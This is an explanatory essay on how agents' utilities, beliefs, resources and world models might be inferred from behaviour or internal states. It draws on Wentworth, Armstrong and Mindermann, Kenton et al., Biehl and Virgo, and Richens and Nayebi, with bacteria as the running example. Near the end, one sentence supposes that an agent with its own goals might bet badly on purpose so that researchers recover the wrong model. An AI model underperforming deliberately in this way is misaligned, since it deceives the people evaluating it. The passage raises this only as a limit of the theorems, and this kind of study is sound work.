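Both accounts give the same ranking of every such offer, so more choices of this kind can't distinguish them. Adding a roulette wheel doesn't help either. On average, 100 yen if state 1 occurs is worth half a dollar to the agent, and a chance $r$ of 100 yen whichever state occurs is worth $0.75r$ dollars. She is indifferent between the two when $r$ is 2/3, so Anscombe and Aumann's method, which takes $r$ as her probability for state 1, gives the same wrong probability as before.

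The general reason is short. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ and $u(s,x)$ the utility of outcome $x$ in that state. Choose any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are zero only where $p(s)$ is zero, and define $v$ by

$$p(s)\,u(s,x)=q(s)\,v(s,x).$$

Expected utility is a sum of such products over the states, so every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions. Choices alone therefore fit almost any probabilities, as long as we let utility vary with the state. When we insist that dollars are worth the same in every state, we pick out one set of probabilities, and when we insist on yen we pick out another. (Jeffrey's theory, discussed earlier, leaves a similar freedom.)

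Savage's axiom P4, which restricts an agent's choices, does not always rule out a bad measuring stick. It requires that the event someone prefers to bet on should not depend on the size of the prize. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that dropping P4 allows utility to depend on the state. But the agent with dollars and yen satisfies P4 whether the observer measures prizes in dollars or in yen, because doubling a prize doubles its worth in each state.

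How much error the wrong measuring stick causes also depends on the agent's utility function. If her utility were the logarithm of her dollars, changing to yen would only subtract a constant in each state, and an observer using yen would infer the correct probabilities. So to know the size of the error, we would already need to know the utility function, which is what we were using the measuring stick to find.

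The same thing can happen with a bacterium's energy. Suppose food is equally likely to be scarce or plentiful over the next hour, and a unit of stored energy is twice as useful to the cell when food is scarce. An observer who assumes energy is equally useful in both cases will infer that the cell treats scarcity as twice as likely as plenty. A biologist could instead measure how often food is scarce and use that frequency to infer the utilities, provided the cell's responses match the real frequencies. Natural selection gives us some reason to expect such a match where the cell's ancestors lived, but less in a laboratory dish.

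### Energy and entropy

Energy is the obvious physical candidate because physicists define it without mentioning agents. In ordinary mechanics, energy is conserved whenever the laws stay the same over time, so a program could look for a conserved energy in a simulated world of that kind. It wouldn't find one in the Game of Life. The rule of that game never changes either, but a single lit square switches off and leaves nothing behind. Someone could still build Dennett's chess computer there, and we might want to ask what its resources are.

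Even where energy exists, the total is never used up. A swimming cell turns chemical energy into heat in the water, and can then no longer use that energy to do work. Similarly, a tank of hot water next to a tank of cold water can run an engine, but after we mix them, the lukewarm water contains just as much energy and can't run one. Physicists track this loss with entropy, so a better candidate for the resource is negative entropy, or how far a system is from the most disordered state that its energy allows.

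*Generalized Heat Engine* rebuilds the ideas of work and heat with biased coins, so that they might apply outside physics. Its main idea is that we can move uncertainty around without reducing the total. Suppose we have 1,000 coins, each with an 11% chance of showing heads, which makes the uncertainty about each coin about half a bit. With a reversible rearrangement, we can pack nearly all of that uncertainty into a little over 500 of the coins, leaving the others almost certain to show tails. Coins in a known state are then a kind of fuel, measured by their number. Amounts of this fuel can be added together, and the measure makes sense in any world whose rules are reversible, even one without energy.

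But the 11% has to come from someone's model. A person who has looked at all the coins has no uncertainty about them, and could set every one to tails without packing anything. Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, and a simulation that we can read completely doesn't come with one. The program would need a choice of which features of the world to treat as known and which as random, and making that choice is close to choosing whose world model to use.

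Leo Szilard's 1929 thought experiment shows how knowledge can be turned into work. A box contains a single molecule. Someone who knows which half it is in can slide in a partition and let the molecule push it into the empty half, which yields up to $kT\ln2$ of work, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Without that knowledge, they would choose the wrong direction for the partition to move as often as the right one.

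This bears on an objection by one of Wentworth's readers. A person could understand the world well enough to design things, raise money and win people over, but not yet have acquired anything or met anyone. She is very likely to succeed, but does she have resources? If knowledge counts, it is hard to say where understanding ends and resources begin. In Szilard's box, one bit of knowledge is worth about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules of energy at room temperature. Nobody would value her knowledge of fundraising that way. Her bits are worth far more because of what they are about, and a second copy of them would be worth nothing to her. So knowledge helps her, but it isn't additive, as a measuring stick must be. Another reader proposed treating reusable things, such as screwdrivers, as tools and not as resources, and knowledge seems to be a tool in this sense.

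Lorell (2024) writes in *Generalized Stat Mech* that statistical mechanics feels as if it should reveal a lot about agency and intelligence, but that attempts to apply it beyond physics tend to be shallow and unsatisfying. Negative entropy does better with a bacterium, which is an ordinary physical system, because it explains why the cell can live on sugar but not on warm water. But it doesn't identify which negative entropy belongs to the cell, since the sugar inside a rival cell is just as far from equilibrium as the sugar inside this one.

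### Whether optimisation at a distance supplied the answer

The rival cell is an example of another reader's objection that more of a resource raises an agent's expected utility only if the agent controls it, and makes things worse if an enemy does. The reader concluded that defining resources might first require defining "you", and that Wentworth's idea of optimisation at a distance might provide that definition. Wentworth replied that his next essay would argue that this idea leads to a natural solution.

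The next essay in Wentworth's series *Basic Foundations for Agent Models* does propose one. It considers many decisions made in different places using different information. In a company, a cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know what happens at one station on an assembly line in Shenzhen. But if that station spends 10 cents more on each item, the shops have to charge about 10 cents more, and if the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the cashiers together sell 10,000 fewer. The distant decisions affect each other mainly through a few totals of dollars and items. Wentworth suggests that these totals are the resources.

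The idea draws on *The Telephone Theorem*, according to which only certain summaries of what happens in one place remain relevant far away. A program could in principle work out those summaries from low-level physics, but no decision could affect some of them. For example, the concrete in the shop's walls carries information about the concrete in the factory's, but nobody in the company can change the properties of concrete, so Wentworth doesn't count this information as a resource.

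He called all this an intuitive story that still needed a proof, and the hard part is showing that the summaries add. They do in some cases. If we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, all the information the flips give about the bias is in the number of heads, which is a sum over the flips. Wentworth claimed that summaries generally add like this. A statistical theorem from the 1930s gives a similar result, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 random numbers spread evenly between zero and an unknown limit. All the information they give about the limit is in the largest number, which can't be found by adding. If two decisions affected a distant outcome only through whichever had the bigger effect, the summary would not be a measuring stick.

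One reader pointed out that we normally think of a resource as something we use up, whereas the telephone theorem is about information that lasts. The reader suggested a possible answer, that money someone spends is gone for the buyer but available to the seller, and asked how to think about resources that people trade rather than destroy. Wentworth answered that he shared most of these confusions. He thought resources had to be more than well-preserved summaries, and that the extra condition would involve control or ownership, and adding. He also had not said what separates an action from an observation, or over what kind of distance a summary has to last.

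The promised solution was therefore only a sketch, with its main conditions missing. The series continued with an essay on a different subject, general-purpose search. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth suggested a possibly better foundation than the telephone theorem, on which the sketch had relied. The theorem he published with Lorell in 2024, *a simple toy coherence theorem*, avoids the problem because it needs no resource once we have decided that only final states have value. A reader of his later work conjectured that coherent behaviour overlaps with thermodynamic efficiency, so that a system's inconsistencies would show up as avoidable waste heat. The reply described the toy theorem as a first version of this idea and the area as ready for more realistic ones.

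### Why more is better

Totals that link distant decisions can also be harmful. *E. coli* releases acids as it feeds, and enough acid in the water will stop it growing. Each moment's feeding adds to the total acid, which affects everything the cell does later. By the sketch's standard the acid should count as a resource, even though more of it is worse for the cell.

We can tell the two kinds of total apart without asking what the cell wants, by looking at what it could bring about. Let $R(e)$ be the set of final outcomes that the cell could reach if it started with an amount $e$ of some quantity, leaving whatever remains of that quantity out of the description of the outcome. Suppose that a larger amount never removes anything from this set:

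$$e<e'\quad\Rightarrow\quad R(e)\subseteq R(e').$$

Then for any utility function over those outcomes, the best the cell can do with $e'$ is at least as good as the best it can do with $e$. For example, if well A is two units of energy away and well B is five, a cell with three units can reach only A, and a cell with six can reach either. However the wells are ranked, the second cell can do at least as well as the first. So we can derive "more is better" from the dynamics instead of assuming it.

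| Quantity | Do amounts add? | Effect of more on what the cell could bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored in the cell | yes | adds outcomes |
| Energy stored in a rival cell | yes | usually removes outcomes |
| Acid in the water | yes | removes outcomes |
| Temperature of the water | no | adds some outcomes and removes others |
| Memory of recent concentrations | not in general | makes some outcomes more reliable |

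This answers the objection about control and allows for diminishing returns, since the tenth unit of energy may add much less than the first. It also excludes the rock, which can bring about only one outcome however much of anything it has. The argument does not cover a machine whose purpose is to run down batteries, because the charge left in the battery is part of the outcome that matters for that purpose.

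But the condition is stricter than it looks. A cell with more sugar in its reserves can do more, but it may no longer be able to end up small and starved, so strictly speaking it has lost an outcome. We have to ignore outcomes like that one, and a purely physical test gives no grounds for ignoring them. The argument is also about the best the cell could do, whereas a real cell follows a fixed rule and might use its extra energy to swim further into poison.

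To say what a cell "could bring about", we imagine its outputs being different while everything else stays the same. We need a boundary to say which events are outputs. A reader of *Optimization at a Distance* described a rock coupled to a person who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state. The rock's state now affects things far away, and it is unclear whether to draw the boundary round the rock, the person or both. We also need to decide which alternative outputs were available. If you can't extract resources from a system, one speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* would call it agent-like only "with respect to you". A market that loses nothing to ordinary traders may lose a lot to someone who knows more. What counts as waste therefore depends on the alternatives we compare the system against.

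### Bits of optimisation

Instead of looking for a substance such as energy, we could measure how much a system narrows down what happens. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box, and after we tip and shake the box it is equally likely to be in any of the four slots on the lower side. We have halved the possibilities twice, which counts as two bits of optimisation. In general, we compare the actual probabilities $P$ with reference probabilities $Q$ that describe what would have happened without the optimiser, and the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

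$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Wentworth proved that this number can only stay the same or fall as we move away from the optimiser. Let $A$ be its outputs and $M$ the next layer of variables that they affect. The optimiser changes the probabilities of $A$, but the way $M$ responds to $A$ is the same with or without it. We can write the divergence for $A$ and $M$ together in two ways:

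$$D(A,M)=D(A)+0,\qquad D(A,M)=D(M)+D(A\mid M).$$

The zero is there because $M$ responds to $A$ in the same way in both cases. The last term is an average of divergences, which are never negative, so $D(M)$ can't be larger than $D(A)$. Repeating the step for each layer gives the theorem.

The invented figures from the start show how many bits are lost between a bacterium's motors and the water around it. If the concentration has been rising, running leads to richer water with probability 0.7 and tumbling with probability 0.5. Measured at the motors, a cell that always runs in this situation differs by one bit from a cell that chooses between running and tumbling at random. Their chances of reaching richer water are 0.7 and 0.6, a difference of only about 0.03 bits.

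Wentworth's readers discussed a larger example, a video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second. A player can supply at most 36 million bits in an hour, so she can't make an event certain unless it had a probability of at least $2^{-36{,}000{,}000}$ under random inputs. One reader noted that this limit depends on the reference. If we compare her with someone who never touches the keyboard, there is no limit to the number of bits. Another reader imagined using only a few bits to change the whole world, by sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence. The reply was that the sender would still need to supply more bits to choose the superintelligence's aim.

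Another reader proposed optimisation power itself as the measuring stick. Pipes, wires and delivery companies turn a small action, such as flipping a switch, into a large effect far away. Under this proposal, something is a resource for a person if it carries the effects of her actions further. The theorem implies that a valve that sends water to a village can't add to the one bit in the choice to open or close it, so the pipe helps by keeping that bit from being lost on the way. The reader had no idea how to turn this into a way of finding resources in a world with strange physics.

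Bits add across independent choices, which is one of the properties we need. But having more of them isn't always better. The mutant that swims away from food narrows down its future as much as a normal cell does. Bits also aren't proportional to what an agent gains. Raising the probability of success from 1/2 to 1 takes one bit and raising it from 1/1,024 to 1 takes ten, but the second increase is only about twice as large.

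To count only the bits that help, we have to say what the system is trying to achieve. *Optimisation Measures* discusses measures that take the utility function as an input along with the probabilities, so that a fall in expected utility counts as negative optimisation. Such a measure can't help us find the utility function. It can also depend on outcomes that never happen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes one that scores outcomes relative to the worst possible outcome, so its value changes if we add a disaster with zero probability to the list of outcomes.

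### ATP as a test case

ATP, the cell's energy carrier, is the most promising measuring stick in a bacterium. The cell uses it to build proteins, copy DNA and supply the phosphate that CheA attaches to CheY. Each process responds mainly to its own conditions, but a molecule used by one is unavailable to the others. ATP's role is much like that of the dollars in Wentworth's company. A biologist could discover this role by tracing molecules, without assuming that the cell wants anything, and numbers of molecules can be added together.

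The value of an ATP molecule is less clear. ATP can drive other reactions only because the cell keeps the ratio of ATP to its breakdown products far above the equilibrium level. In a dead cell at equilibrium, the few remaining ATP molecules could do no work. A living cell also makes and uses ATP continuously and holds only a small stock, so most of its reserves are in its food, and a count of ATP alone would miss them.

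A cell can also have the energy to swim but no way to steer. The motors that turn its flagella run on protons flowing into the cell, not on ATP. If the cell runs out of ATP but still has more protons outside than inside, it keeps swimming but can't tumble, because CheA has no phosphate to pass on. More proton flow can't make up for the missing ATP unless the cell can convert one into the other, so we can't measure its situation with a single number.

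Counting bits is misleading here. The stuck cell always runs, so whether the concentration is rising or falling, it scores the full bit at its motors compared with a cell that chooses at random. To detect the fault, we have to check whether what the motors do still depends on what the receptors sense.

### What a solution would have to show

A program that met Wentworth's challenge would take as input only the state of a world and its rules. If it needed a boundary around a system, it would have to find one or give a separate answer for each boundary we tried. For each quantity it listed as a measuring stick, it would have to show from the dynamics that amounts add across decisions, and that having more of the quantity lets the system inside the boundary achieve more across a range of goals stated in advance.

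It would also have to specify the states in which a unit of the quantity is worth the same. Otherwise an observer using the list might repeat the mistake with the yen and read a difference in worth as a difference in belief. If the worth varies, as the worth of energy does between a starving cell and a fed one, the program would need a way to measure the variation without already knowing what the system believes.

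We could test a candidate program on a detailed simulation of a bacterium with all the labels removed. It should pick out something close to stored energy and leave out the acid and the temperature. For a rock or a sealed box of gas at equilibrium, it should return an empty list. The chess computer in the Game of Life would be a harder test, because that world has no energy and the people who wrote the program could not have known beforehand what it should return.

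## Whether behaviour is enough or the model must be found inside the system

A program that searches a simulated world for resources can read everything in it, including the inside of every cell, but a biologist with a microscope may see only where the cells swim. On the predictive view, only the swimming needs explaining. But if a utility function's inputs are variables in the system's own model, the biologist may have to look for that model inside the cell.

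### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

A system's behaviour depends on its goal and on how well it pursues that goal, but an observer sees only the behaviour. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a policy $\pi$ as the output of a planner $p$, which turns a reward function $R$ into behaviour, so that $\pi=p(R)$. The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to infer $R$, but doesn't know $p$, because real agents make mistakes. They proved that $\pi$ does not determine the pair $(p, R)$.

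Take a cell that runs when the concentration is rising and tumbles when it is falling. At least four pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| picks the move with the highest expected reward | more sugar is better |
| picks the move with the lowest expected reward | more sugar is worse |
| picks the move with the most immediate reward | 1 for running on a rise or tumbling on a fall |
| ignores the reward and follows the cell's rule | anything at all |

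All four produce the same moves in every dish, including dishes nobody has tried, so watching the cell for longer can't distinguish between them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the cell, because someone who believed that it hated sugar and was very bad at avoiding it would take the sugar away.

Choosing the simplest pair, measured by the length of the shortest program that computes it, probably won't give us the true one. Any program for a pair also gives us the policy, since we can run the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair in the last row copies the policy into the planner and sets the reward to zero. This makes it about as simple as the policy, so it is within a fixed number of bits of the simplest possible pair. The true pair for a person probably needs a longer program, since it also has to specify which of her actions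 are mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the second row, adds only a few bits to any pair.

The main reply is that this argument leaves out things we know about planners. If we assume that a system does better than chance at getting what it wants, we can rule out the second row. If we also require the planner to work for many different rewards, we can rule out the last row. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we need such assumptions, but point out that we cannot get them by observing behaviour.

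Looking inside the system helps only partly. Suppose we find a signal in an animal's brain that rises with food, and a circuit that picks whichever action is expected to produce the strongest signal. We then have good evidence that planning and reward are separate parts. Someone could still call the signal "harm" and describe the circuit as maximising harm. Few people would, but that description also fits the anatomy.

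Even when we know an agent's goal, its past behaviour may not tell us what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, assumes that a world model guides an agent's behaviour and derives bounds on what the agent might do in environments where it hasn't been observed. Suppose an animal wants food, and in every maze so far the food, a smell and a light have all been at the same end. It may have learned that food goes with the smell or that food goes with the light. If new mazes put the smell and the light at opposite ends 30% of the time, we can predict only that it will go to the smell in 70% to 100% of them. To narrow the range, we have to put the smell and the light at opposite ends and see which one the animal follows.

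### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who considers only what the rock does might still think it is trying to stop the water. They argue that the test in *Agents and Devices*, which compares how well different descriptions compress behaviour, could wrongly classify the rock as an agent because it leaves out what would have happened in a wider pipe.

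In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares goes left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.7,$$

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Kenton and colleagues pair each with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness $p$, the mechanism of $U$ is the cheese's usual location $q$, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's rule for choosing. An experimenter changes $X$ by picking the mouse up and moving it once. She changes the mechanism of $X$ by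 altering the ice in the same way for every trial, so that the mouse has time to learn about it.

| Stays on chosen side ($p$) | Cheese on right ($q$) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A mouse that learns will change its rule when either the ice or the cheese's location changes. To find these links, the experimenter counts mechanisms as variables and holds all but two variables fixed. She changes one of the two and, if the other responds, draws an arrow from the first to the second. Repeating this for every pair gives the full diagram, which here has arrows from the mechanisms of $X$ and $U$ to the mechanism of $D$.

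She then has to separate what the mouse values from what is merely useful to it. If she makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse is, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. It does adjust to the cheese's location, although getting the cheese has no further effects in the model. She also makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, to check that the mouse adjusts because of what its choice brings about. The mouse then stops adjusting to the cheese's location as well. The arrow from the mechanism of $U$ to the mechanism of $D$ passes both tests, so the algorithm labels $D$ a decision and $U$ the utility it serves.

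Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent in the system maximises expected utility after every change the experimenter makes. The theorem therefore lets us find the maximisers among the chosen variables if we already know that any agents present are maximisers. It does not cover a real mouse that adjusts only some of the time. The diagram shows which variable the utility function takes as input but not whether more of it is better, because a mouse that did its best to avoid cheese would respond to the same changes and produce the same arrows.

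A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards it earns. The training process would adapt to a change in the effects of the program's actions, but the finished program usually wouldn't.

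A single *E. coli* cell resembles the finished program. If an experimenter killed every cell that swam towards sugar, the survivors' descendants might, after many generations, swim away from it, but no cell would rewrite its own rule. On this definition, the lineage is a better candidate for an agent than the cell, and it adapts to survive rather than to reach sugar.

### How the answer depends on the variables chosen

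The procedure starts from a list of variables, and a different list can give a different agent. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
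| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

If we leave the blueprint out of the diagram, the thermometer becomes the decision instead, because people would have made a different thermometer had they measured temperature on another scale. If we leave out the correct reading, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each of these diagrams correctly describes the effects of changing the variables it contains.

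The same thing can happen with a bacterium. Suppose a model has only two variables, which end of a channel the cell reaches and whether it finds sugar there. When an experimenter moves the sugar to the other end, the cell goes there, and when both ends or neither have sugar, it shows no preference. Its choice of end therefore counts as a decision and the sugar as its utility. If the model also includes the receptor readings and the cell's move each second, the diagram no longer contains a decision, because the rule that takes readings to moves is the same wherever the sugar is. A biologist could get either answer about the same cell without making an error, depending on which variables the model includes.

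Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels are relative to a frame, as Abel and colleagues later argued about agency in general, and advise choosing variables that we care about and know how to measure and change. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to know whether a particular program is trying to influence its users, but it doesn't settle which variables a bacterium has.

### Agents made of other agents

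Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward each action will bring. Training pushes the actor to choose actions with high predicted reward and the critic to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to such a program and found two agents, neither of which had the reward itself as its utility. The program as a whole still learns to get reward, and they suggested that a coarser diagram without the critic would show a single agent that maximises reward.

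*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proved that the coarser diagram is a valid simplification. Intervening in the detailed system and then simplifying the result gives the same probabilities as simplifying first and making the corresponding intervention in the coarse diagram. The paper defines an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, such as choosing the option with the highest expected utility. A mechanism variable is an agent if it responds as that standard requires, whatever the other mechanisms are.

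They concede that every mechanism variable is an agent if we allow any utility function, because a constant function makes every response optimal. They therefore restrict their claims to non-trivial agents, whose behaviour must differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a rock that stays the same whatever we do to the pipe.

But the restriction doesn't exclude trivial utility functions. A plastic shelf that grows brittle in a sunny climate bends differently under a load than it would in a cloudy one. Its response changes with the setting, and it is optimal under a constant utility function, so it meets the definition of a non-trivial agent. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* handle the shelf better. The shelf would become brittle even if nothing depended on how it bent, whereas the mouse stops adjusting once its choice makes no difference.

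Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a collective cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms that make it up respond to any other mechanism. The proof assumes that the simplification keeps the different inputs to the collective's decision distinct. For example, describing separate rocks as a pile does not make them an agent.

To measure how closely a group resembles one agent, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treats each country as a single utility maximiser. They compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that assumes pollution stays the same.

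| Voting system | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

So the same citizens can look like a single maximiser or not, depending on how their country combines their votes. The researchers learned this without finding beliefs or a utility function inside the country. But they did choose the form of the country's utility function in advance, copying the form they had given the citizens' functions. A country that did badly on this test might do better with another function.

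### Reading beliefs from a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know how a system's internal state changes, and ask whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational actions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with a hidden state. The agent receives signals that depend on the hidden state, and its actions affect how that state changes. Its reward depends on both the hidden state and its actions.

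The system is a machine with inputs, an internal state $m$, and an output $\omega(m)$ that depends only on that state. An interpretation consists of a POMDP and a map $\psi$, which turns each internal state into a set of probabilities for the hidden states. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Whenever an input moves the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the beliefs $\psi(m')$ are those that Bayes' theorem gives, starting from $\psi(m)$ and taking account of the action and the input.
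- The output is the best action for those beliefs, so $\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the POMDP.

Their example comes from a problem Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine produces output 1 when this number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise.

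Start the machine at 0.5, where it produces output 2. In Sondik's problem, the next hidden state is then 1 with probability 0.45. Input 2 has probability 0.1 if the new hidden state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. If the machine receives input 2, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{0.1\times0.45}{0.1\times0.45+0.6\times0.55}=0.12,$$

and the machine's own rule does move it to 0.12. Another input 2 takes it to about 0.105, which is below the threshold, so it switches to output 1.

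The rewards exist only in the problem we use to interpret the machine, which never observes them. Biehl and Virgo call the payoffs they list rewards, but these outputs are optimal only if we treat the payoffs as costs. When the hidden state is 1, the payoff is 4 for output 1 and 0 for output 2, yet the machine produces output 2 when it is certain that the hidden state is 1. Changing the sign of every payoff fixes the example without changing the machine. As Armstrong and Mindermann would expect, an observer could get the goal backwards and find nothing in the machine to correct the mistake, unless they assumed that its choices are good ones.

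The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. We could interpret a cell as believing there is sugar ahead even in a dish that contains only the indigestible substance from the earlier examples. The beliefs must also follow Bayes' theorem exactly, which rules out most real chemistry. Suppose a cell counted how many more rises than falls it had sensed on a single run. If its receptors were right 70% of the time, a lead of two rises would put the odds that it was heading up the gradient at $(7/3)^2$ to 1, a probability of about 84%. Methylation tracks recent concentrations much more loosely, so at best it approximates such a count.

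This approach also assumes that someone has already separated the machine from its surroundings. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tried to make that separation by looking for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living things fit that description, but so do soap bubbles, and the thesis does not define what it means for such a pattern to pursue a goal.

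### Why one machine can have several interpretations

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with a POMDP that it solves, so the same machine can be part of more than one agent. Any machine whose current state and input fix its next state solves at least one POMDP. To construct it, let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's state, and let the reward be 1 whenever the output is the one the machine produces in that state. The machine's beliefs about the hidden state are then certain and stay correct after every input, and its outputs are optimal.

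An observer can therefore interpret Sondik's machine either as uncertain about a world with two hidden states or as certain about a copy of itself. The observer can interpret a thermostat in the second way too. The second interpretation is the history-matching utility function with internal states in place of histories. Examining a system's internal states does not avoid triviality if the observer can invent the hidden states and rewards afterwards.

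We could require the hidden states to correspond to something outside the machine. That would exclude the copy, but we would then have to specify the correspondence, which is the pointers problem. We could also prefer the shortest interpretation, but this faces an objection from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity.

### Competence that requires a model

Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents need world models* that we can recover a world model from the choices of any agent that succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent sees in full, and fixed rules that let the agent get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent accepts goals as instructions and that, for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible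 chance.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the true probability that a second of running leads to richer water is $p$, and we ask an agent to run in the same situation $N$ times. It must first commit to reaching richer water at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and it succeeds if it was right. A perfect agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switches when $k$ is close to $pN$. An imperfect one can switch a little too early or too late, but if it were far out, it would be choosing the much less likely alternative and would fail too often. If $k^*$ is the value at which it switches, then

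$$\left|\frac{k^*}{N}-p\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p=0.7$, $N=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate is within about 0.048 of the true probability, and with $N=10{,}000$ it is within about 0.005. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have more accurate information about what its actions do.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the requirement that the agent do well at every goal. The agent may choose partly at random, and only its average shortfall $\bar\delta$ over these bets has to be small. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and ½, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

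$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}+\bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma},$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The number $\gamma$ separates clear bets from those so close to a coin toss that a wrong choice costs almost nothing. With $\gamma=\tfrac14$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\bar\delta=0.01$, the two terms add up to about 0.032. Longer goals shrink only the part that depends on $N$. An agent with a good average can still be badly wrong about a few situations, and making the goals longer does not change that.

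Nayebi's results also cover agents that cannot see the full state of the world, and they constrain what such agents must store. Suppose two cells sense the same concentration now, but one reached it through a rise and the other through a fall. Running leads to richer water with probability 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. A cell with no memory must treat the two cases alike, so it is right half the time on average, whatever it bets on. A cell that remembers is right 70% of the time. The cell without memory therefore falls short of the best possible score by $1-0.5/0.7$, or about 29%, and any cell that does much better must differ internally between the two cases.

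Yes-or-no bets show only which outcome an agent thinks more likely. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on an event and taking a lottery with a known chance of success, much like Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel. With lotteries at $K$ evenly spaced chances, the average squared error is at most $2\bar\delta+1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is now the average shortfall on these choices. For ten lotteries and a shortfall of 0.001, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.07.

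If two agents both do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the clear bets require, their memories must be the same except for how their states are labelled. This is close to the theorem that defenders of privileged variables need, but the result depends on who chooses the bets. If the bets were all about receptor binding, for example, the agents would agree about receptor binding.

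### Predicting is not the same as valuing

These theorems identify what an agent can predict but not what it values, because the researcher supplies every goal and assumes the agent tries to achieve it. An agent that had learned the probabilities for sugar, temperature and acidity would make the same bets no matter which of the three it would pursue if left alone. An agent with strong goals of its own might also bet badly on purpose, and the researcher would then recover the wrong model.

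The probabilities also come from the agent's choices, so the theorems for fully observed environments do not locate the model within the system. An enormous table with an answer for every goal would satisfy them, as would a program that plans. Nayebi's memory result does require different internal states for different histories, but it does not specify the form of those states.

Even the recovered predictions can leave out part of what the agent believes. Nayebi describes two worlds. In one, a coin toss decides the outcome whatever the agent does. In the other, one of the agent's two actions reverses the result of the toss. Each action succeeds half the time in both worlds, so bets on these actions cannot show which world the agent believes it is in. If its utility depended on whether its action had changed the outcome, the bets would not reveal the variable it cared about.

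None of this applies directly to *E. coli*, which cannot take instructions. Its ancestors faced many environments but never a list of goals to choose from. The memory argument still gives a reason to expect any cell that swims up gradients well to keep some record of recent concentrations, as *E. coli* does through methylation. It gives no reason to expect a variable for sugar, because a cell can do well without one in a habitat where sugar is what usually binds to its receptors.

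### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what "utility maximiser" means. A cell that plans and a cell that looks up its moves in a table might behave identically under every change an experimenter could make. If only the planner counts as a utility maximiser, no behavioural test can be enough. For real systems the table is rarely a serious possibility, because it would need an entry for every history the system might have.

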